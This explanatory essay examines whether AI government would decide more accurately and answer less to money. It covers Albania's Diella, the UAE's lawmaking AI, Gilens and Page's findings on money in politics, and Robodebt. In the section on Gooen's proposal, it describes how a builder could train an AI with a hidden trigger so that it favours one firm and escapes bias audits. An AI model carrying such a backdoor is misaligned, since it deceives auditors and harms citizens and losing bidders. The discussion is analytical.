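# Government by AI: would it decide more accurately and answer less to money?

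## What AI government means, and the two claims made for it

AI government is any arrangement in which an artificial intelligence system makes, or in effect settles, decisions that bind citizens, such as who receives a benefit, which firm wins a public contract, or what a law says. Algocracy is a wider term for a system in which algorithms of any kind structure and limit people's part in public decisions. People who favour AI government mostly give two reasons. The first is that an AI might judge the consequences of a policy better than politicians do. The second is that an AI has no bank account and no election campaign to pay for, so the usual ways of buying a decision might not work on it.

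*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes agencies, courts and legislatures each adopting AI for their own purposes, mostly without the public noticing. This is more piecemeal than the single machine ruler that popular discussion tends to imagine. Schneier and Sanders do not expect full government by AI any time soon.

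### From advice to command

How much power an AI holds in government depends on what happens to its output. One can picture a ladder with four rungs.

At the lowest level of AI government, the AI only advises. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its Cabinet in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a Cabinet AI Advisor, which according to the Dubai Media Office analyses the programmes, policies and legislation that come before ministers. Some judges also use AI as an adviser. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, began in 2024 to ask AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge who does this may have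 no duty to tell anyone, so nobody knows how common it is.

The next level above advising is drafting. In 2023, lawmakers in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI, and a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States have since reported using AI in their work. A drafter probably has more influence than an adviser, because people who receive a finished text usually amend it rather than start again.

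At the next level up, the AI decides and a person can veto the decision. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a pilot in six states in January 2026. Private vendors in the pilot use AI to screen requests for prior authorisation, the approval a doctor needs before giving certain treatments. A reader commenting on Schneier and Sanders's essay noted that a human clinician has to review the denials.

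At the highest level, the AI decides alone. A small example would be a camera system that read a number plate and posted the fine before any officer had looked at the picture. A large example, still only a proposal, is the handover, in which humans deliberately transfer governing power to an AI they believe to be aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims its designers or users intend.

On the two lower rungs, the AI's role is advisory and a person makes the decision. On the two upper rungs, its output is binding, meaning that it has legal or practical force by itself. This distinction is harder to apply in practice. If a clinician has two minutes to review each refusal and overturns almost none, the system is deciding those cases, regardless of the rules on review.

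### Accuracy

The claim that AI would govern more accurately conflates the ability to predict a policy's effects with the ability to choose goals.

A government considering a higher cigarette tax might ask whether it would cut teenage smoking by 5 percent or by 15, and whether that cut would justify taking more money from poor smokers who don't quit. The first question has a factual answer, even if nobody learns it for years, but no amount of data can settle the second. An AI might be better than a finance ministry at forecasting, a skill researchers have begun to test, without being any better at judging the trade-off. In practice, forecasting also involves choosing aims, because somebody has to decide which effects the forecaster should count and over how many years.

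Much of what governments do concerns externalities, which are costs or benefits of someone's action that fall on others and are not in the price. A factory, for example, pays for its coal but not for its neighbours' asthma. Better prediction would help a lot here, because no market price measures the damage. But predicting how many extra hospital visits the smoke causes, which is a matter of fact, doesn't settle how many the town should accept in return for the jobs.

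Legitimacy, the right to rule, is also different from the ability to rule well. If a passer-by walked into a courtroom and announced the correct verdict, it would have no legal force. Philosophers have long made this point against rule by experts of any kind, and it applies to AI too.

### Four ways for money to reach a decision

"Independence from money" has even less of a single meaning. Money reaches public decisions through bribery, lobbying, campaign finance and control of whatever tool produces the decision, and AI changes each differently.

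The claim that AI would answer less to money looks strongest for bribery, a payment in return for a decision, because the AI has nothing to spend the money on. A briber would have to pay the people around it instead, such as the official who enters the data.

Lobbying is harder to shut out. Much of it consists of giving busy officials information, arguments and ready-made text, which can work even on an official who would never take money. An AI that reads public submissions will also read those from lobbyists.

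An AI never stands for election, so it needs no campaign money, but the politicians who appoint it, fund it and can switch it off still have campaigns to finance.

AI gives private interests more ways to influence government through control of the tools it uses. They can influence the choice of training data, the objective, the vendor's payment and the approval of updates. The Medicare pilot, for example, already rewards vendors financially for using AI to turn down care as wasteful, and critics have called it a bounty on denying treatment. The contract directed the technology towards denials, but Schneier and Sanders observe that the same technology could just as well minimise the time it takes to approve necessary care.

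The general name for this is capture, which happens when money, access or control of the process shifts a public decision towards a private interest. It need not involve a crime. If the members of a taxi licensing board all own taxis, and the board finds every year that the city has enough taxis, the board is captured even if every member believes the finding.

### What money buys from human governments

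To judge whether AI would be an improvement, we need to know how much money sways existing governments. The best-known answer comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They also scored the balance of major interest groups for and against each change.

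Taken one at a time, all three predicted what the government did. Gilens and Page then put them into a single regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient for elites fell only from 0.81 to 0.76 and that for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, which several journalists shortened to "oligarchy". It got less attention that the model as a whole explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

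Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence on policy with a regression. Across the 1,779 questions, support in the two groups correlates at 0.94 (0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error). *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, instead counts how often each group got its way when they disagreed. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 questions, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a split that chance could easily produce.

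The count obscures one advantage of the rich. American institutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one, and Branham and colleagues found that the rich saw the changes they wanted pass more often than the middle did. A change that the rich wanted and the middle opposed became policy 37 percent of the time, against 26 percent for a change that the middle wanted and the rich opposed. The poor did somewhat worse than either group, mostly because the other two blocked what the poor favoured. Policy therefore tilts toward the rich, but much less than the coefficients of 0.76 and 0.03 suggest.

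Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has also challenged the result. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he argued that even where the middle and the rich disagree, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), he reanalyses Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at questions where the income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. This restriction, though it seems an obvious way to find out which group gets its way, sets up Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data vanishes or reverses in the pooled data.

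The questions with a gap fall into two sets, changes that the rich support more and changes that the poor support more. Within each set, changes with more support among the poor pass more often. But changes in the first set pass more often overall, and they also tend to have less support among the poor. Combining the sets therefore makes low support among the poor seem to go along with passing, which cancels the positive relationship within each set. Enns checked this by applying Gilens's method to simulated data in which policy responded equally to rich and poor. The method still showed almost no response to the poor and a strong response to the rich.

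Gilens and Page's 2014 regression did not restrict the questions in this way, so the paradox does not apply to it directly. Enns objects instead that its result varies widely with the size of the correction for survey error, which nobody can determine precisely. He also does not claim to have shown that politicians listen to the poor. When he simulated a government that responded to only one income group, his corrected method wrongly found a response to both. In his view, these data cannot settle the question either way. He thinks they can support a comparison between the public as a whole and organised business, whose estimated influences are statistically indistinguishable.

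Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia, accepted the methodological point and asked how much it changes. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"?* (2026), a published exchange with Enns, Gelman noted that proposals are still more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than others do. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage, because most of the affluent may still oppose those proposals. In 1986, for example, only 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare. The two men agree about the very rich. The 90th percentile in 2022 was a family income of just over $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The data therefore don't show how much influence billionaires have, and Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply between the 90th percentile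 and the top.

Advocates of AI government therefore cannot cite a measurement of how much bought policy it would remove. The evidence is firmer on the narrower question of who gets access to policymakers.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment inside a real lobbying effort. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings to win support for a bill to ban a chemical. The members were all from one party, and none had yet sponsored the bill. In every district the people who would attend had given money to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes and randomly chose one in each group to receive an e-mail about a meeting with "local campaign donors". The other two received the same e-mail about "local constituents".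 The e-mails did not suggest that anyone had given to the member being contacted.

| Most senior person the office made available | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | .07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | .006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | .005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | .26 |

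The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if the label made no difference. Donors got meetings with more important people, but not noticeably more meetings. The counts are small, with three offices offering constituents a meeting with the member or the chief of staff and eight offering donors one. The study also provides little evidence about what access achieves, since only nine members went on to sponsor the bill, in equal proportion in the two groups. Kalla and Broockman concede that some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

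Not every such experiment finds an effect. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, reports an experiment that used freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no evidence that donors have greater access. But a city is legally required to answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet, and favouritism should be easier to find where officials have a free choice.

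Access matters because officials' time is scarce, and time spent with a donor is not available to anyone else. The best argument that government by AI would answer less to money may be that software can read ten thousand submissions without having to choose whose to read first. A well-funded group could still write most of them.

### Gooen's case, and the reply to it

The principal-agent problem underlies most worries about corruption. A principal gives a task to an agent who has his own interests and knows more about his own actions than the principal does. Homeowners have this problem with builders, and voters have it with ministers. The standard remedy is to appoint an overseer, but the overseer is another agent, so somebody has to watch him too.

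Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, thinks AI offers a way out of that regress. In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (2024), an essay on an effective altruism forum, Gooen imagines trying to ensure, with 99.99 percent certainty, that no one on a team of twenty ever takes a bribe or intentionally deceives. This looks impractical with human oversight alone, since few people would agree to constant surveillance. An AI system has no privacy to protect, so its designers can open it to constant monitoring from the start. Limited AI "watchers" could then check the humans, flagging serious misconduct and keeping everything else they see confidential, while human evaluators would test the watchers.

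Gooen would start with the AI companies. Regulators would require them to meet strict integrity standards before building more powerful systems, which would give the companies a reason to invent tools for meeting those standards. Other organisations, including the regulators, could then adopt the tools, and the standards would rise again. He wants AI to advise and audit ministers and chief executives, not replace them. For sensitive actions, he suggests requiring both human and AI authorisation, because he thinks few schemes would fool both.

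The 99.99 percent figure is a target. Gooen reports no system that has reached it and no experiment that has tested for it, and leaves open how anyone would measure it. To confirm that a team deceives at most once in ten thousand opportunities, an auditor would need to see a great many opportunities and recognise every deception among them.

One commenter doubted that technology is the bottleneck, because large organisations already neglect simple good practices, such as attaching probabilities to forecasts, when those practices do not suit the people in charge. Another argued that government needs some harmless lying to broker compromises, and that a literal-minded watcher could wreck an international agreement over a white lie.

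The most damaging reply concerns bias. If an official makes racially biased decisions, the commenter wrote, one can question him, examine his justifications and remove him. A trained neural network is an enormous array of numbers that nobody can interpret as reasons. A corrupt builder could bias it through the training data or the reward it learns from, and the bias would not show up in the code. The label "fair algorithm" would then hide the corruption, and power would concentrate with whoever built the system. Gooen answered that humans are often black boxes with huge flaws too, and that he would trust a decision backed by both a person and an AI more than one backed by only one of them. He added that AI could write conventional software to a formal specification, which people can check, and that this software could make the decision instead of the AI.

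The commenter overstates how hard it is to catch a biased network, since there are ways to do it without reading its numbers. Kalla and Broockman changed a few words in an e-mail to congressional offices and found that the offices favoured donors. An auditor can run the same kind of test on an AI thousands of times in an afternoon, keeping every other word the same, which no official would tolerate. But such a test finds only the biases that the auditor thinks to look for. A builder who wanted to favour one company could train the system to do so only when some unusual detail appeared in the file, and an auditor who did not know the detail would find no bias. An AI is probably easier to check than an official for crude and general prejudice. The commenter still seems to be right about deliberate, hidden favours to a particular client, at least while the client or his friends control the training.

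The dispute is partly about what it takes to hold someone to account. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a public administration paper, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to inform the forum about his conduct and justify it. The forum can question him and then passes judgement, and he may face consequences. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went through all of this after allegations of nepotism. She had to answer before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and the publicity ruined her reputation.

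Bovens stresses that publishing information is not yet accountability if no particular forum examines it, so a government that released its AI's code and records would have done only part of the first step. A forum could question a language model, which will explain any decision on request, but nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that produced the decision. Making an AI face consequences is harder still, because it has no career to lose and no reputation that it minds losing. Bovens's definition of accountability includes the possibility of consequences, so under it somebody else has to bear them when the AI decides badly, perhaps the minister who adopted it or the head of the firm that trained it.

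## AI in public office: Albania's procurement minister and the Emirates' lawmaking system

Albania was the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama, about to begin his fourth term, presented a cabinet that included Diella ("sun"), a computer-generated woman in traditional Albanian dress. Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, in which private firms bid to supply the state. Reuters reported in *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* that the government gave no details of any human oversight and did not address the risk that someone might manipulate the bot.

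The case for AI government is stronger for public procurement than for most of what a state does. Software can compare the prices and specifications in bids. The sums are large, at more than a billion dollars a year in Albania. The country also has a long record of corruption, which it needs to control to join the European Union, as it hopes to do by 2030.

### What Diella does in a tender

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped citizens find public services on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. AKSHI still oversees it. The face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actor who had signed a one-year contract for the portal assistant and then saw the avatar become a minister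 during a live broadcast. She is suing for €1 million, according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The government says her claim has no basis.

Prime Minister Rama announced Diella as a minister, but the president's decrees left it off the list of 16 cabinet members. Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person. Article 2 of the decree appointing Rama instead made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

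A tender has many steps, and officials use their judgement at most of them. A public body decides what to buy, writes the technical specification and calculates a ceiling price. It chooses the criteria for comparing bids and how much each counts. Firms then prove they are eligible and submit offers. Evaluators score the offers, somebody signs the award, and the losers can appeal.

In the autumn of 2026 Rama described Diella's part in these steps in a speech, which the Media and Information Agency published in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page on a new system of centralised purchasing. Diella would keep a virtual file on every business, linked to more than 40 public registers, so that firms would no longer have to collect certificates from various offices before bidding. It would also supervise the writing of specifications, the calculation of ceiling prices and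 the scoring of offers. People would still make the decisions. This puts Diella on the lower rungs of the ladder, with the advisers and drafters, well below a minister who awards every tender.

Even this was still a plan, as Rama said in the same speech that Albania was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also spoke of AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn at the signing of an agreement on technical help from the United Nations' procurement office, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW a month after the appointment that Diella was "just a chatbot", and in February 2026 he still saw no public evidence that it had become anything more. As of late 2026, there was no public record of Diella awarding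 a contract or rejecting a bid.

According to Charter97, however, analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, credited Diella in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they called Albania's overall compliance with European standards "problematic". Since Rama was still announcing the start of construction almost a year later, it is hard to see which decisions they meant. They may have been crediting Diella with the effects of electronic procurement tools that Albania already had.

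### The court case

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concern the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and had given the prime minister a responsibility that appears in neither the constitution nor any law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority.

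The deputies lost on jurisdiction, according to the announcement printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The court can review acts that lay down general rules, but it held that these passages affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers, but the deputies were not a party to one. It can also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that there was no office-holder in this case.

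The court's full reasons followed on 9 November. The court wrote that a virtual minister is a computer program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. The court described Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the passages down as unconstitutional, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

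The government kept its decrees because Diella is not a minister. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. If later judges follow that reasoning, an award made by Diella alone would presumably have no legal force, and a losing bidder could challenge the public body behind it. This settles, at least on paper, who answers for the AI's mistakes. It does little about officials who sign whatever the system recommends, because the law would treat those decisions as their own.

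### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, three months after the appointment, Albania's special court against corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Politiko reported in *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* that prosecutors had accused eight people of manipulating the agency's tenders and alleged that two businessmen had set up a criminal group to do it.

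The fullest account in English is IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors allege that senior officials steered tenders to the group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Diella's development is not among the suspect tenders.

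By August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted. Later that month police arrested one of the two businessmen. The High Court has since released the former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, from house arrest. She must report to the judicial police twice a month, may not leave the country and was still under investigation on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). No court has yet tested the evidence against her or the others.

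The allegations do not show that anyone tampered with Diella, but several of the methods they describe would work just as well if a machine scored every bid. A firm that drops its appeal because its owner fears for his life loses the contract, however fairly the computer compared the offers. Tender criteria can also be written to choose the winner before any scoring begins, and prosecutors suspect that the criteria in some high-value tenders favoured particular companies, as Gazeta Shqip reported in *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

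### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose two firms bid for a contract, and the scorer is honest and never makes a mistake. Bid A is cheap and mediocre, and bid B is expensive and good. Each bid gets a score out of 100 for price and another for quality, and its total is a weighted average of the two.

| | Price score | Quality score | Total with price 60%, quality 40% | Total with price 40%, quality 60% |
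| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bid A | 100 | 60 | **84** | 76 |
| Bid B | 70 | 95 | 80 | **85** |

Whoever sets the weights can decide which bid wins. If *w* is the weight on price, from 0 to 1, bid A scores 60 + 40*w* and bid B scores 95 − 25*w*. They tie when *w* is 35/65, or about 54 percent. An official who lowers the weight on price from 55 to 50 percent therefore moves the contract from A to B.

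Either weighting is defensible, since a hospital may reasonably care more about quality when it buys a scanner and more about price when it buys printer paper. To choose the weighting that favours a particular firm, the official needs only a rough idea of what each firm will offer, which is not hard to get in a small market. An audit of the scorer would find that the scores were calculated correctly.

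A specification can have the same effect more crudely if it demands a certificate only one firm holds. The register of certificates also matters, because Diella would rely on its entries and somebody has to maintain them.

A government could partly remedy this by fixing the weights for each class of purchase years in advance, before anyone knows who will bid. AI could also help, perhaps more than it could by scoring bids, by comparing thousands of past tenders and flagging criteria that shift between purchases in a way that suits a single supplier. But somebody has to decide what the system flags and who sees the results. The charges against AKSHI have led people to ask whether an AI minister could be programmed to ignore some evidence of corruption, according to a New York Times report that Alfapress republished. Hoxhaj, a scholar quoted in the report, answered that "only time will tell"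 and noted that the government had not interfered with the investigation.

### Recourse, resistance and the case for automation

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota used Albania as their example in a 2025 New York Times opinion piece. They worry that people whose democratic institutions are failing will welcome rule by algorithm before anyone has made the algorithms transparent or given citizens a way to challenge them. Citizens who lose out would then feel wronged and have no recourse.

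Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks better design could address much of this worry. His own objection, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025 as *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, would apply even to an algorithm that worked perfectly. He argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with one another, challenge their superiors and delay carrying out orders they think are wrong, and judges block executive actions. This slows the government down, but it also protects citizens from a ruler who would abuse his power.

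Gooen's case for AI oversight starts from the principal-agent problem and assumes that a good agent faithfully does what the principal wants. Livermore replies that in a liberal democracy even an elected government should meet resistance from the people who carry out its orders. He would reserve the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support institutions in which people can still argue and refuse. He uses "algoarchy" for a system that has lost this resistance, in which the state becomes far more powerful and fewer people control it. Keeping a human in the loop does not by itself prevent this, because workers who sit alone in cubicles and click "approve" have formal control but no colleagues to argue with and no habit of refusing.

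Livermore thinks Albania may be a defensible place to rely on algorithms, because the corruption is real and comparing bids looks like a technical job. He still thinks procurement is partly political. Steering a contract to a relative is corrupt, but awarding contracts to a newly established community can help bring it into political life, and local officials who control some spending can build alliances against the governing coalition. An algorithm that removed favouritism might also remove these political effects.

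His example about communities is the weaker argument. Plenty of corrupt officials would describe their favours in those terms, and a legislature that wants to help a community can write the preference into law, where everyone can see it and a scoring system can apply it. His point about scattered power is harder to dismiss, and it applies to Albania's reform whether or not Diella works. The new model moves the ministries' purchasing to a single central operator, and the decree places the virtual minister under the prime minister.

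The AKSHI case also supports him. The suspicions came to light because prosecutors were free to pursue the government's own agency, and the entrepreneur's appeals were so obstructive that someone allegedly resorted to kidnapping. Automating the award of contracts would not have replaced the prosecutors or the appeals.

There is also a decent case for automation. The Albanian government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. If the system logs every step, an investigator could find out who changed a weight, when, and which firm gained from it, whereas a conversation between an official and a bidder leaves no trace. Fewer discretionary steps would also mean fewer opportunities for bribery. A firm that needs papers from several offices meets several officials who can delay it until it pays a bribe, and the virtual file would remove those meetings. The promise of an incorruptible minister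 depends on clever AI, but linked databases would provide most of this benefit.

The log would cover only what passes through the system, so it would miss cash in wine boxes. A record also does little unless a forum with the power to act on it reads it, which is Bovens's point about accountability. Albania's special prosecutors are such a forum, and the log would probably be more useful to them than to Diella.

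Rama defends the country's procurement with figures. The share of procurements awarded by direct negotiation without prior notice fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. Small and medium-sized firms win 93 percent of contracts, about twice the European share, though he concedes that Europe's economies are structured differently. He compares a scandal to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones do not.

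These figures are counts of procedures and contracts, so a few very large rigged tenders would barely affect them. A favoured firm can also be small, and a tender can attract three bidders even when the criteria suit only one. To the extent that the figures do reflect cleaner procurement, Albania achieved it with ordinary law and software, before Diella had scored any bids.

### The Emirates' plan to write law with AI

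In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. The host country, the United Arab Emirates, already had a more ambitious project. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI in drafting and revising laws.

The office's first task is to build a database that connects federal and local laws with court judgments, administrative procedures and public services. AI would search it for gaps and contradictions and help draft new legislation. It would also use large amounts of government data to track how existing laws affect the population and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the system would make lawmaking faster and more precise, and the government expected it to shorten the process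 by up to 70 percent.

That figure was a forecast, made before the system existed. The cabinet has since announced two AI advisers for itself, but they leave the decisions to ministers. There appears to be no independent comparison of how long laws took before and after, so the claim about speed is untested. There also appears to be no public list of the amendments the AI proposed or of how often ministers accepted them. The claim about precision would be harder to test, because a quick, fluent draft can still contain a contradiction that nobody notices until a case reaches court.

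Drafting is only part of the time it takes to make a law. In a parliamentary democracy, much of the rest goes on consultation, committee hearings and bargaining for votes, which faster drafting does not shorten. The Emirates have less of this. Seven hereditary rulers choose the president, and there are no political parties. The 40-member Federal National Council can discuss bills but cannot block them. The rulers appoint half of its members and select the citizens who can vote for the other half. Such a government can put AI into lawmaking quickly because few people can stop it.

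Albania's institutions are weak by European standards, and its opposition disputes the May 2025 parliamentary election. Even so, opposition deputies disrupted the session at which Rama presented Diella, and the speaker suspended it after 25 minutes. Reporters asked what data the system used, and 39 deputies challenged the decrees in court. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella had distracted the opposition, which debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. That may be true, but the public knows as much as it does about Diella's limits because many people were free to object to it.

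Rulers who face no competitive elections have no campaign donors to repay, so money already has one less way to influence them. But the Emirates' ruling families have large business interests, and an AI that faithfully serves the cabinet will serve those interests too. As for accuracy, a system that tracks the effects of laws could be especially valuable to such rulers, because voters and the press give them less warning when a policy fails. They also have less reason to trust the data, since people who are afraid to criticise the government in public may be no more candid when an official asks them how a law is working. An elected government that adopted the same system would hear about its failures from other sources, and could lose office because of them.

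### AI candidates

In a few elections, voters have been able to choose a human candidate who promised to follow an AI. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI run the administration. He came third with about 4,000 votes.

AI Steve, a chatbot version of the businessman Steve Endacott, stood in Brighton Pavilion in the British general election of July 2024. It talked with voters and collected their policy ideas. A panel of local people would score the ideas, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament according to the scores. AI Steve received 179 votes, or 0.3 percent, and finished last.

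The following month Victor Miller entered the primary for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, on behalf of VIC ("Virtual Integrated Citizen"), a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology. Endacott would have taken his instructions from voters, but Miller proposed to let the AI make all the decisions of the office while he did whatever required a human body. During the campaign OpenAI shut down his chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, which showed how much such a mayor would depend on a supplier. VIC received 327 votes, about 3 percent.

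These totals are weak evidence of public opinion on rule by AI, because independents with little money and no party rarely do well, whatever they propose. Opinion polls are a better guide. Human politicians who use AI as a tool have done much better. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered voters' questions, and came fifth with about 154,000 votes. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, which won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025 and 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

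## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Diella has not yet awarded a contract, but governments have used computers to make smaller decisions for years, and two of these systems did harm on a national scale. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients demands for money they did not owe. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents and treated many of them as fraudsters. Neither government used advanced AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, and the Dutch model only scored applications to select which ones officials would check.

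### How Robodebt created debts

Australian benefits depend on how much the recipient earns each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings as they go along. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid them, often for a whole financial year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government checked the reported earnings against the employer's total by spreading that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

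Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings, all of which she reports correctly. The system spreads the A$26,000 her employer paid her evenly across the 26 fortnights, so it records A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. For simplicity, the table uses a full benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

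| Per fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim made | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she had the job, but she claimed no benefit then, so this does not offset the apparent overpayment. The method is reliable only for people whose pay stays the same, and they are less likely than most to need benefits for part of a year.

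Officials had compared the same two sets of data for years without this result. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to be only a reason to look more closely. Compliance officers took about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. The plan for Robodebt was to carry out 866,857 reviews covering three past years. Officials could attempt so many because recipients now had to do the checking. They were told by letter to explain the mismatch online, and if they did not reply or could not prove their earnings, the system averaged the employer's figure and raised a debt.

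Many people had no way to prove their earnings. The demands covered earnings from as far back as five years, while the department's website told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the responsible division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to go online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients made contact. Others logged on and confirmed their total annual earnings because the figure was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people subject to the online system had debts that came from averaging.

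### The legal warnings and the settlements

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Jonathan Beach (2026) said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging income might be inconsistent with a law that referred to actual fortnightly earnings. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. A few weeks later, the proposal prepared for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

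In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme. Officials gave him new legal advice that supported averaging. When he asked for the earlier advice, they gave him a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In his report, he found that the scheme followed the law, and ministers cited the report against their critics for years. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department did not act on the advice. The Solicitor-General reached the same view in September 2019, and two months later the government stopped raising debts by averaging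 alone.

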